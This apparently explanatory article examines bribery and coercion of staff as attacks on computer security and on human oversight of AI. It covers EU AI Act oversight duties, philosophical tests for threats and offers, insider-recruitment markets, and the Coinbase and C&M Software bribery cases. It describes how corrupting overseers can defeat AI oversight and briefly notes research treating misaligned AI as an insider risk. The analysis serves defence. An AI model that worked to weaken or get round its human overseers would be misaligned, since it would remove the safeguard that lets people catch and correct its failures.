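# Bribery and Coercion of Staff as Attacks on Computer Security and AI Oversight

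## What bribery, coercion and human oversight of AI mean

Bribery and coercion are two ways of attacking an organisation through an insider, a person with authorised access to its systems, premises or information. In bribery, the attacker offers money or another benefit so that the insider knowingly misuses their position. In coercion, the attacker uses threats or force so that the insider knowingly acts against their own judgment. In social engineering, by contrast, the attacker deceives or manipulates a person into helping unwittingly. All three are attack vectors, the routes by which an attacker gains access to a system or defeats one of its safeguards.

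Human oversight of AI is a safeguard in which people monitor an AI system and step in to prevent or reduce harm. The reviewers, evaluators and auditors who do this work (oversight personnel) are insiders, and anyone who wants the system to keep misbehaving has a reason to bribe or coerce them.

### One password reset, three ways

Suppose a help-desk clerk can reset any employee's password, and an attacker wants to get into the finance director's account. The attacker could phone the clerk and pose as the finance director, and the clerk would reset the password believing the request was legitimate. The attacker could instead bribe the clerk with two thousand dollars, in which case the clerk knows the request is illegitimate and agrees to it anyway. Or the attacker could coerce the clerk by threatening the clerk's family. The clerk then also knows the request is illegitimate, but would refuse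 if refusing were safe.

| | Does the clerk know the request is illegitimate? | Is the clerk willing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social engineering | No | Yes, as part of the job |
| Bribery | Yes | Yes, for the money |
| Coercion | Yes | No |

The system log shows the same reset whether the clerk was deceived, bribed or threatened, but the defence that would have worked depends on which it was. A stricter identity check, such as calling the finance director back on a known number, would probably keep a deceived clerk from making the mistake, because that clerk wants to get it right. It does much less about a bribed or threatened clerk, because that clerk carries out the check and can falsely record that it was passed.

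A duress signal is a covert sign, such as a special code, that a person is acting under threat. It is useful against coercion because a threatened clerk may want help, but a bribed clerk has no wish to send one. For bribery, some organisations use an integrity test, a staged offer or opportunity that shows whether staff refuse and report it. A two-person rule requires two authorised people to approve an action before it takes effect, so its protection depends on the second clerk's motives rather than the first's.

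### Offers and threats

The bribe "do it and I'll pay you" and the threat "refuse and I'll hurt you" both attach a consequence to a choice to make one option look better than the other. Something else must therefore distinguish a bribe from a threat.

The usual way to tell a threat from an offer goes back to a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. It uses a baseline, which is the normal or expected course of events without the proposal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry describes the test as comparing this baseline with whichever outcome of the proposal the target likes less. If that outcome leaves the target worse off than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. Otherwise it is an offer. An armed robber makes a threat, because someone who refuses gets hurt and people who keep their wallets normally don't. A travel salesman makes an offer, because someone who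 refuses gets no holiday but wouldn't have had one anyway. The clerk who turns down two thousand dollars is also no worse off than normal, so that proposal is an offer too.

"Normal" can mean what the target can predict or what morality requires. In Nozick's own example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer by the predicted baseline but a threat by the moral one, and surely it is a threat. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses whichever the target would prefer. Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion is the standard starting point for later work, keeps to the moral baseline and adds a second requirement, that the target must have no reasonable choice but to give in.

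These puzzles matter because attackers can combine threats with payment. A blackmailer might hold compromising photographs of the clerk, demand a reset, and promise money as well. An investigator who looked only at the clerk's bank statements would see a bribe. Philosophers call this combination of threat and offer a "throffer". The baseline test counts it as a threat, because refusing still leaves the clerk worse off than before the blackmailer turned up.

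The bribe can also come before the threat. The clerk takes a bribe for a reset in March, and in June the attacker asks for another reset and hints at telling the employer about the first. The moral baseline awkwardly implies that the June proposal is not a threat, since nobody is entitled to have their employer stay ignorant of a bribe they took. But the clerk expected silence and would prefer it, so Nozick's rule makes the proposal a threat. That seems the more useful answer for security, because by June the clerk is acting out of fear and might take a way out if the employer offered one.

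Very tempting offers are harder to classify. Joel Feinberg measured coercion by the pressure on a person's will, so on his account a large enough bribe to a clerk who is deep in debt could count as coercive. David Zimmerman proposed a narrower test, under which an offer is coercive when the person making it also keeps the target from something better. For example, an employer might offer a destitute islander a pittance while preventing anyone from building a boat. The Encyclopedia entry suggests that this dispute may be mostly verbal, because the coercion lies in the interference with the boats. On that reading, an indebted clerk who takes the money has been bribed rather than coerced, however desperate they were, unless the attacker helped cause the debt.

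A security team needs a broader definition of coercion than Nozick's, which excludes direct physical force and threats that fail to make the target comply. Failed threats matter because whoever made them may try a colleague next.

How much blame a threatened person deserves for giving in is a separate question, and the answer affects attackers too. If an organisation forgives everyone who yields, yielding becomes more reasonable and threats become more effective, while forgiving nobody reduces what attackers gain from threats, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes. But a clerk who expects dismissal has less reason to come forward after giving in, a drawback of severity that the philosophical argument leaves out.

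### All three as insider risk

Security practitioners classify all of this as insider risk. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider more narrowly than most, as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. It defines insider risk as the security risk that comes from trusting people or, in its extension of the idea, AI systems. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, a page from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, uses a much wider definition that includes anyone who has or once had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, including former employees. The definition in CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* covers people who do damage "wittingly or unwittingly", so it includes a clerk who is deceived into causing harm.

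Martin and Mercer sort insiders by characteristics that include intentionality and external influence, and these two separate the cases well. Intentionality is the extent to which the person knows that the action is illicit and potentially harmful. External influence is the extent to which an outsider manipulates, directs or coerces them. The deceived clerk is unwitting and manipulated. The bribed and threatened clerks both act intentionally, the first at an outsider's direction and the second under an outsider's coercion. An employee who sabotages a server over a grudge also acts intentionally, but no outsider influences them.

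Martin and Mercer also report that most known insiders became active after joining, and that fewer arrived with hostile intentions. If so, vetting people when hiring them is not enough, because the bribe or threat may come years later.

### What oversight personnel do

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define human oversight as one or more people supervising a system, usually with the power to change how it runs or what results from it. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describe the job more fully in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*. Overseers look for inaccurate outputs, malfunctions, unsafe states, and outputs that may violate fundamental rights, such as discriminatory ones. When they find a problem, they can overwrite the output, take manual control, stop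 the system, or call in the developers. The paper also sketches a threat model for oversight teams, which is a structured account of what needs protection, from whom, and how an attack could happen.

The overseer can be someone other than the user. When a patient talks to a mental-health chatbot, for example, the patient is the user, and the overseer is whoever watches the conversation for signs of danger, such as talk of suicide.

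Human oversight of AI usually means overseeing a system while it runs, though people can also oversee its design or review it after something has gone wrong. Someone watching autonomous vehicles may have seconds to respond, while someone checking a hiring recommendation has time to think. Some overseers are doctors or judges who can assess an output on its merits. Others are trained to spot failures but have no expertise in the task. Evaluators who test a model before release and auditors who inspect records afterwards fall outside the narrow, run-time sense of oversight, but a corrupt auditor can let a dangerous system through just as a corrupt operator can.

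### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, oversight of some AI systems will be a legal duty. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to do the following:

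- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

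According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has a matching duty to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in it.

Article 14 also contains a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Criminals might also have a lot to gain from one corrupt official in these areas.

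None of these rules apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's examples of such systems are in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

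### Four conditions for effective oversight

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but does not define the word. Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be mitigating risk, and they argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. They lack it if their stop button isn't connected to anything, or if their organisation ignores overseers' decisions by default. They also need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation they are deciding on, including the risk and what would reduce it. A judge who sees a program's high risk score for a defendant may then notice mainly the facts that fit the score, and so lose some of that access.

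Self-control means that the overseer can decide on any of the available actions and follow through. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, someone watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles lacks it because the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides high rankings for applicants of colour may have plenty of knowledge, power and self-control, but the oversight still fails.

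All four are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. They also affect one another. Sterz and colleagues think that self-control often comes before knowledge and causal power, and there is some experimental support for a link. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link to the crash, than participants who had one. (That is evidence about how people perceive their position. It does not show that they actually knew less.)

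Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. On this account, bribery changes an overseer's intentions but leaves them responsible for what happens, because they still understand the system, can stop it and have self-control.

Coercion is harder to classify. Ditz and colleagues treat it as a loss of self-control, since somebody else is steering the overseer's actions. Yet many people respond to threats deliberately, and Sterz and colleagues distinguish fake options from real ones that are merely unattractive. A reviewer who could press the stop button, but would face terrible consequences, arguably still has the option. If so, an employer can counter a threat by reducing the harm it could do, for instance by protecting the reviewer's family.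 If the threat has actually broken the reviewer's will, protection that arrives afterwards is too late for that decision, and someone else must be able to step in.

Intentions are the hardest of the four to build into a system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with ill intentions or conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though satisfying work might make good intentions more likely. Sterz and colleagues found counterparts in the AI Act for causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but little direct equivalent for fitting intentions, because the Act regulates what people do, not their motives, though its heavy penalties do give companies a reason to comply. A hospital could train its overseer well, give them full authority and a working stop button, and meet every item on Article 14's list while that overseer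 was taking bribes.

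## Why bribery and coercion are studied less than deception

Ditz and colleagues call coercion and bribery "less discussed" in cybersecurity research, just after a remark on social engineering. Several of them are government security specialists, so their impression of the field deserves some weight, but they did not count papers to check it. If they are right, someone protecting an oversight team will find plenty of advice about deceptive emails and much less about bribed or coerced reviewers.

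### The two works behind the claim

Ditz and colleagues cite one work on corruption and one on coercion, and neither seems to be about bribed or threatened employees.

The work on corruption is *Corruption as a Cybersecurity Threat in the New World Order* (Holovkin, Tavolzhanskyi and Lysodyed, 2021), an essay by three criminal-law scholars in Kharkiv. They start from Transparency International's definition of corruption, "the abuse of entrusted power for private gain", and apply it mostly to state power. They argue that a country whose government makes decisions corruptly will have weak cybersecurity. They want better-educated officials, more information literacy among citizens, and respect for national heritage. The essay contains no cases or data on employees who sold access, and it doesn't describe how an attacker would approach one. One passage, drawn from an article on American cyberwar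 doctrine, uses the word in a different sense and warns about "corruption of computers", meaning damaged software.

The work on coercion is Steven Weber's 2017 article *Coercion in Cybersecurity: What Public Health Models Reveal*. The title suggests the kind of coercion that governments use in public health, such as quarantine or compulsory vaccination. Such models usually serve as examples of how to organise a collective defence, as *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (Dykstra and Yurcik, 2026) shows. That paper argues that companies spend too little on security because they earn nothing for the protection it gives other people's systems. If Weber's article is about coercion for this purpose, it concerns governments coercing those who neglect their security, which is very different from a criminal threatening a clerk's family.

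So the two citations do little to show that attackers gain access through bribes and threats. Attackers do, but other evidence is needed to show it. The poor fit of the citations is slight evidence that the subject is neglected, since a well-known study of threatened employees would have been the obvious thing to cite. The evidence is only slight because bribery and coercion are two of the eleven attack vectors listed, and Ditz and colleagues may not have searched for long.

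### Whether anyone has measured the gap

No published review appears to compare the number of studies on bribery and coercion with the number on deception. The closest is a systematic review, *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?* (2024), which describes insider-threat research as strongly divided between technical and non-technical approaches, with the non-technical branch generally less known. That may be why security engineers seldom come across research on bribes. The division doesn't show that bribery is studied less than deception, because non-technical researchers study both.

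The same review gives phishing (sending deceptive messages meant to get people to click a link or hand over a password) as an example of collusion between insiders and outsiders. But an employee who falls for a phishing email hasn't knowingly colluded. Anyone who counted papers under a heading like "collusion" would therefore mix studies of deceived employees with studies of bribed ones.

DFRLab's *The Impact of Corruption on Cybersecurity* reports that no national cybersecurity strategy in the Global South recognises corruption as an important issue for critical infrastructure networks. DFRLab defines the Global South as every country outside the sixty that Transparency International's corruption index ranks as least corrupt. The report, which is mainly about corruption in software purchasing, finds few studies of the subject but "countless anecdotes".

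Deception may well deserve most of the research attention, because an attacker can send a million phishing emails in an afternoon but usually has to bribe or threaten people one at a time. Even a careful count of papers would not show whether bribery and coercion are neglected. That would require comparing each vector's share of the research with its share of the damage, and reliable figures for the damage done by bribes and threats don't seem to exist. The average across all organisations is also a poor guide for an oversight team. Approaching people individually is more worthwhile when the targets are a few well-trained reviewers who are hard to fool and guard something valuable.

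### Testers may deceive staff but not bribe or threaten them

The best-documented explanation for the gap comes from security testing. A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack it, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. In European finance, many of these tests follow TIBER-EU, a set of rules published by the European Central Bank (ECB). The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes tests that imitate real attackers' methods against a bank's live systems and staff, with only a small group inside the bank knowing beforehand. Testers may gather employees' passwords, use "email, telephone and in-person ruses", and send people into the organisation under a false pretext. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) requires red teams to have skills in social engineering and physical break-ins, and calls for phishing emails written in the bank's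 own language.

Risk management guidance for TIBER-EU, an influential testing scheme, has told organisations to list forbidden activities in their contracts with testers. Its examples include blackmail, bribing or threatening employees, and destroying equipment. It is a safe guess that most other penetration-test contracts have a similar limit, since bribing an employee is a crime in many countries and threatening one is a crime almost everywhere.

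A bank that goes through such a test can therefore learn how its staff respond to a convincing phone call, and it learns nothing about how they would respond to an envelope of cash. Since the usual interval between tests is three years, that difference builds up. The advice from Ditz and colleagues has the same imbalance. For social engineering they recommend practical exercises, such as simulated phishing campaigns and role-play. For coercion they recommend reporting procedures, secure whistleblowing channels and preparation for working under stress, and for bribery, training plus rules on conflicts of interest. They also define a red team as using every method that a real attacker might, but leave bribery and coercion off the list of attacks that red teaming counters. (They leave social engineering off it too, so the omission isn't peculiar to bribes and threats.)

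Simulated attacks are a cheap source of research data. An employer can send the same fake phishing email to ten thousand people and count the clicks, and researchers have used such exercises in trials of anti-phishing training. Threats can't be simulated this way, because a fake threat against someone's child causes real fear for as long as the person believes it.

The argument is weaker for bribery than for coercion. Nobody can ethically simulate a serious threat, but organisations can simulate bribes and mostly choose not to. Some police forces have for decades used simulated bribes, called integrity tests, on their own officers, and economists study bribery in laboratory experiments with real money. An employer could also stage a bribe if it accepted the legal risk and the resentment of staff who found out.

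### Hidden cases and misleading labels

Another common explanation, plausible but mostly conjectural, is that employees and employers hide what happened. An employee who took a bribe has an obvious reason to keep quiet, one who gave in to a threat may still fear whoever made it, and the employer might prefer a quiet resignation to a trial. But companies also have reasons to hide successful phishing, so embarrassment alone can't explain why deception is studied more. A better explanation may be that phishing leaves messages in hundreds of inboxes, where a security team can find them even if nobody fell for them. If an employee declines a bribe offered on a private phone, the employer learns of it only if the employee reports it.

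DFRLab offers some support for this in the case of governments. Few in the Global South have publicised the part that corruption plays in their IT. Its main example is Pakistan's tax authority, which spent $80 million of a 2019 World Bank loan on upgrading a data centre. A US official later accused the authority of running pirated American software there. About a year after that, a suspected Russian gang got into more than 1,500 of the centre's computers, reportedly with the help of pirated and unsupported Microsoft software. The authority has never named the vendor involved. DFRLab treats this as procurement corruption, and it may have been, but no bribe has been proven, so anyone compiling breach statistics would presumably record the case as a hack.

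If an official did take a kickback, it would have been for helping a software seller cheat the buyer, and the gang that came later may have had no part in it. This would not be bribery as an attack vector in the usual sense. Such corruption still weakens security, because vendors rarely send updates to people running pirated copies, so known flaws stay unpatched. But we can learn little from it about bribes offered by attackers.

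Even when a case is well known, its label can leave out why the insider acted. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) quotes a US National Insider Threat Task Force definition that sorts cases by the harm done: espionage, terrorism, unauthorised disclosure or the loss of resources. A report that uses only these categories would not show whether the person who leaked a file had been bribed, threatened or fooled.

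Breach statistics have a similar problem. Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* groups incidents into broad patterns, one of which is the misuse of privileges by insiders, and the total for that pattern doesn't show how many of those insiders an outsider had bribed or coerced. However, VERIS, the public coding scheme behind the report, has separate codes for bribery and extortion, listed with phishing under "social" actions. The investigation needed to choose the right code is probably often missing.

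### Threat models, products and vocabulary

Some technical work excludes coercion from the start. In his 2008 paper on Helios, an online voting system, Ben Adida recommends it for student governments, clubs and similar groups in which coercion is not a serious concern. This was sensible, because someone can always stand behind a person voting at home. Designers exclude such attacks because they can't prove how a frightened person will act in the way they can prove properties of an encryption scheme.

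Other methods leave out bribery and coercion without saying so. Later work by Ditz and colleagues analyses human oversight with STRIDE, a checklist that sorts threats by what happens to the system: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. None of these categories covers why an authorised person misbehaved. An analyst can still list a bribed reviewer under tampering, but has to think of bribery without a prompt from the checklist. Particular papers and methods have been well documented to exclude or overlook these attacks. Whether this has held back research as a whole is conjecture, because the people who would study bribery might not have been reading threat models anyway.

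The suggestion that few products address bribery and coercion is also conjecture, and partly wrong. An employer can buy a filter for phishing emails because they pass through its mail server, and no comparable product can inspect an offer made in a car park. But software that monitors what insiders do can flag an unusual download whatever the motive, and Pistillo and colleagues list monitoring of user activity on all classified networks among established US government measures. A shortage of products might also be a result of the lack of research rather than its cause.

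Ambiguous terms make the literature on bribery and coercion harder to find. In security studies, "cyber coercion" usually means one state putting pressure on another. Flemming and Rowe, in *Cyber Coercion*, give the example of a country that faces invasion and disables the network on one enemy ship to show that it could do the same to the whole navy. Demarest, Jost and Schub (2024), in *Bureaucracy and Cyber Coercion*, find that officials are more optimistic than the public about the value of coercion. Neither subject involves threats against staff such as system administrators. "Corruption" is an equally awkward search term, since it can mean bribery or damaged data. These ambiguities would make even a fair-sized literature look small to someone searching by keyword, though they don't show whether it is in fact small.

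### Fields that do study bribed and threatened people

Much relevant work exists outside mainstream cybersecurity. Intelligence services recruit insiders, and their officers have long summarised the usual motives as MICE, for money, ideology, coercion and ego. Espionage researchers can draw on court records, and Katherine Herbig's reports for the US Defense Department catalogue American cases since 1947, including the spies' motives. Pistillo and colleagues mention two of the best-known spies. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official with access to counterintelligence data, sold secrets to Moscow for cash and diamonds. Ana Montes, a senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency who knew the identities of covert agents, worked for Cuba out of conviction and took very little money, so a search for unexplained wealth would probably have missed her. This evidence is limited to spies who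 were caught, sometimes after decades, and those who were never caught may have behaved differently.

Insider-threat programmes apply some of this experience routinely. The US measures that Pistillo and colleagues list include vetting people against common guidelines, continuing to vet them after hiring, and approaching anyone who seems to be heading towards a damaging act. They list these because they want the government to adapt them to AI models, which they also regard as insiders. The vetting guidelines cover both bribery and coercion. They treat serious debt as a possible motive for selling information, and close ties to people abroad as something a foreign government could use to apply pressure.

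Research on insiders has its own journal, *Counter-Insider Threat Research and Practice*. The bibliography of *Toward an Insider Threat Education Platform* (2024) lists an article from the journal on "intentional, ambivalent and unintentional" insiders, and several studies of narcissism, psychopathy and other traits that might identify a risky employee. Someone who acts under threat might count as ambivalent. But personality studies are much less useful against coercion than against bribery or sabotage, because an attacker can coerce even a loyal and stable reviewer by threatening their child.

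Economists have worked on bribery for half a century. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), Gary Becker and George Stigler considered officials whom violators would like to bribe because their job is to catch violations. They proposed paying these officials more than they could earn elsewhere, so that losing the job would cost them money. Holovkin and colleagues relay a similar recommendation from an economist, to hire civil servants on merit and pay them competitively. An AI overseer is more like Becker and Stigler's officials than like a help-desk clerk, because an attacker may only need the overseer to do nothing, whereas the clerk has to do something, such as reset a password.

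Cryptographers call beating a secret key out of whoever holds it a "rubber-hose" attack. In the 1990s some of them began to design encryption that lets a person under pressure reveal a harmless decoy message. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2005), by Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson, went further by requiring that a coercer be unable to tell whether the voter obeyed. The secret ballot works on a similar principle, and it also works against vote-buying, since buyers have little reason to pay for a vote they can't check.

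### What is missing and what a practitioner can borrow

Knowledge of how bribery and coercion work is mostly scattered across fields that have different journals and use different words for the same thing. A security team could collect a useful amount of it in a few weeks. But there seem to be no reliable figures on how often attackers approach employees, how many employees refuse, or whether training makes a threatened person more likely to ask for help. There is even less evidence about AI overseers.

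The borrowed ideas also fit an oversight team unevenly:

| Field | What to borrow | Where the fit is poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage research | A list of motives that goes beyond money | Most cases involve states and long relationships, whereas a criminal may want one favour |
| Insider-threat programmes | Repeated vetting and early, supportive contact with staff in trouble | Private employers usually have less legal power to investigate staff than governments do |
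| Economics of corruption | Pay and the risk of dismissal as a defence | A higher salary does little for someone whose family is in danger |
| Voting and cryptography | Leaving the attacker unable to check whether the target obeyed | Auditors need to know who approved what, and an attacker can often see whether the AI system is still running |
| Breach coding | Separate codes for bribery and extortion | Somebody has to find out the motive first |

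The breach codes are the easiest of these to adopt. An oversight team can add three questions to its incident form: whether the person knew the action was wrong, whether they were willing, and whether an outsider had asked for it. The form should also cover offers and threats that staff refused, because the system's logs won't record a refusal.

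## How bribed employees give attackers access and information

An attacker who bribes an employee is usually paying for a look at records, a change to an account, login credentials, an approval, or silence. A support agent can photograph a customer's file. A phone company employee can move a victim's number to the attacker's SIM card, known as a SIM swap, so the attacker receives the security codes the victim's bank sends by text. Someone in IT can hand over a username and password. A bank employee can approve a payment they should stop, and a fraud investigator can choose not to open a case.

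Most of these are tasks that somebody at the company performs every day. TrendAI's *What Cybercriminals Look For in Corporate Insiders*, based on two years of watching criminal forums and chat channels, concludes that the most valuable insiders have the authority to approve transactions, restore accounts or get past fraud controls, not just access to a system. In parcel delivery, for example, online marketplaces, sellers and buyers all accept the carrier's tracking scan as proof of where a parcel is, so a worker who records a false "delivered" scan can release a fraudulent payout without any special computer privileges.

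Controls against outsiders mostly check whether someone is who they claim to be and whether their job permits what they are doing. A bribed employee legitimately passes both checks, so firewalls and stronger passwords don't stop a support agent from photographing records on a screen. If the employee sells a password instead, the attacker can log in and do whatever the employee could. More useful controls limit how many records one person can open, require a second approver, or compare the records people open with their assigned work. Employees who are bribed to stay silent are the hardest to catch, because failing to raise an alarm often leaves no trace in the logs.

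### Brokers, escrow and payment

The simplest deal involves only a buyer and an insider, but a market with middlemen has also developed. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises a 2026 report on this market, *Insiders for Hire*, by the threat-intelligence company Intel 471. Some recruiters advertise publicly or approach chosen employees directly. Others pay for referrals or hire brokers to find someone. Some accomplices apply for jobs at the target company and misuse their access once hired. Some insiders, or people who claim to be insiders, advertise themselves.

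A broker finds a corrupt employee for the buyer, and presumably also keeps the two from learning much about each other. If so, arresting the buyer may not reveal who the employee was.

A buyer might pay an insider for each action, buy a batch of data once, share the proceeds of a fraud, or pay the insider on an ongoing basis. Neither side can sue if the other breaks the deal, so they use safeguards from legitimate trade. In escrow, a third party holds the money until the insider delivers. Buyers also pay in stages or ask for proof of access first.

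An employer can't count on finding bribes in a bank statement. In the Brazilian case described below, Pandagle reports in *Tragic Fall* that a motorcycle courier delivered the bribes in cash.

### What posts on criminal forums can show

Intel 471's report is based on 85 records, including 45 attempts to recruit insiders and 12 advertisements for services that an insider would carry out. Another 15 were claims of some insider capability, 11 of them claims of access. The rest included offers of data, a recruitment guide and a complaint. Transport was the most common industry, appearing in 19 leads, followed by technology in 17 and telecommunications in 15. A single lead can name several industries, and Intel 471 could not confidently assign another 26 to one industry. The company warns that the figures describe its sample and do not measure how common insider threats are in each sector.

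Flashpoint, a competitor, publishes much bigger numbers. Its *Insider Threats* (2026) counts 91,321 posts in 2025, by 17,612 authors in 10,475 channels. The total covers recruitment, insiders' advertisements and general discussion. The article also gives an average of 1,162 posts a month, which is far too low for that total. The average probably refers to the 12,783 posts that Flashpoint singled out as notable, because it matches that number divided by the eleven months or so that the industry data cover.

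Flashpoint's *Insider Threat Report* for October 2026 counts 9,731 posts, but only 927 were unique. The average message appeared about ten times, so the total is a better measure of spam than of how many employees are for sale. The number of unique posts was 8.2% higher than in September but 18% lower than in July, when Flashpoint found 1,132, according to TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats?* The October report alone would therefore give the false impression that the market was growing.

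The number of insider posts a company finds depends heavily on where it looks and what it counts. Intel 471 counted 41 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins*, while Flashpoint's total for the same year was more than two thousand times as large. A third company, NordStellar, found 25 posts seeking insiders in twelve months, according to BetaNews' *Cybercriminals recruit malicious insiders via the dark web*.

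The companies also rank industries differently. Retail leads Flashpoint's October table with 192 unique posts, ahead of telecommunications with 108 and financial services with 101. Transport, which ranks first in Intel 471's sample, has no row of its own in that table, though some transport posts may be among the 428 that Flashpoint couldn't assign to an industry.

It isn't clear whether buyers or sellers do most of the advertising. In July 2026, about three-quarters of the unique posts Flashpoint counted came from self-described insiders, whereas more than half of Intel 471's records were attempts to recruit. Of the 15 notable posts Flashpoint picked out in October, seven came from recruiters and eight from sellers.

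Most importantly, the posts are only advertisements, and Flashpoint's analysts could not verify the offers and claims in them. Someone who claims to work at a bank may be a scammer who plans to take a deposit and disappear, and a recruiter's post doesn't show that any employee replied. But much recruitment happens in private channels, so the public posts could also understate the problem. The companies that count these posts sell protection against insider recruitment, which gives them some reason to make the market look large.

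The posts are still useful for learning what criminals want and from whom. If a post names an employer and a role, that employer should probably warn the people in that role. But the counts don't show how likely a criminal is to approach a given team. TrendAI expects AI companies to be the next valuable target, but this is a forecast.

### Coinbase's support agents

In May 2025 Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that someone had paid several of its overseas support staff to copy customer records. In a filing to the US securities regulator, Coinbase (2025) reported that the staff took names, addresses, images of passports and driving licences, the last four digits of Social Security numbers, partly hidden bank details, and account balances. The bribed staff had no access to customers' funds and took no passwords. Criminals used the records to pose convincingly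 as Coinbase employees and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency.

At least some of the agents worked for TaskUs, an outsourcing company, at a service centre in Indore, India. Weiss and Roberts (2025), in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, cite a source who put the pay there at $500 to $700 a month. They also exchanged messages with an anonymous person who claimed to be one of the hackers. This person said that one team bribed the agents and collected the data, another defrauded the customers, and the two shared the proceeds. Two security researchers who had spoken to the same person found the account credible.

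*Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a lawsuit against TaskUs. The complaint alleges that the hackers paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account, and that one employee sometimes took 200 photographs in a day. That would be $40,000 a day, or more than five years' wages. It seems unlikely that the hackers paid for every photograph, but $200 alone was about a third of a month's pay.

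The complaint also alleges that this employee and an accomplice recruited colleagues, and that team leaders and managers were complicit. TaskUs rejects the allegations and says it found only two employees who stole data. It dismissed 226 people at the Indore centre in January 2025, and the complaint says it did so because it couldn't identify everyone involved. No court has decided which account is right.

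In the months before the disclosure, Coinbase's monitoring caught support staff opening records they had no business reason to open, and Coinbase fired them. But the company concluded that these cases belonged to a single campaign only after 11 May, when it received an email demanding money to keep the theft quiet. A team that treats each corrupt employee as an isolated case can easily miss that one buyer is paying them all. The theft may also have begun earlier than Coinbase first thought, since the complaint dates its start to September 2024 and Coinbase had dated the breach to late December.

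The theft affected more than 69,000 Coinbase customers. Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million the hackers demanded and put the same amount into a reward fund, according to its *Protecting Our Customers* (2025). In December 2025 its chief executive announced the arrest of a former support agent in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025). The company first estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million. It paid $311.2 million in cash during 2025 for customer reimbursements and direct legal costs, according to its annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026).

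### C&M Software's IT worker

C&M Software connects Brazilian banks to the central bank's payment systems, including the instant payment system Pix. Apura Cyber Intelligence (2025) reconstructed the attack on the company from press reports and police statements. In March 2025, somebody approached a junior IT worker in a São Paulo bar and gave him about $1,000 for his login details. In May, he received about $2,000 more for entering commands that let the attackers connect remotely. Correio Braziliense (2025) reports that he confessed to the police and put the total at 15,000 reais (about $2,700, according to Greig in *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*).

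Between 2:03 and 7:04 a.m. on 30 June, the attackers stole 541 million reais (about $97 million) in 166 transfers from the reserve account of BMP Money Plus, a C&M client. A reserve account holds money that a financial institution keeps at the central bank to settle payments with others. Two more institutions told the police that they had lost 104 million and 49 million reais, and some press estimates of the total are far higher.

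Apura believes the attackers used their access to C&M's systems to reach the digital keys its clients use to sign payments. The payment system then accepted the transfers because the signatures were valid. It ran no fraud check of its own because it relies on the sending institution to do that first. One bribed worker therefore helped the attackers defeat safeguards at companies he didn't work for. But he may not have been their only way in, since there are signs that they also used other credentials.

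BMP discovered the theft before C&M did. At four in the morning, an employee of another bank phoned a BMP executive about an incoming transfer of 18 million reais. The executive then saw other transfers going out, and BMP took until seven to stop them. Police arrested the IT worker three days later, and the authorities froze about 270 million reais.

The C&M incident was bribery, although the company attributes it to social engineering. By the company's own account, the stranger introduced himself as "connected to hackers" and promised money, so the worker can hardly have thought the request was legitimate.

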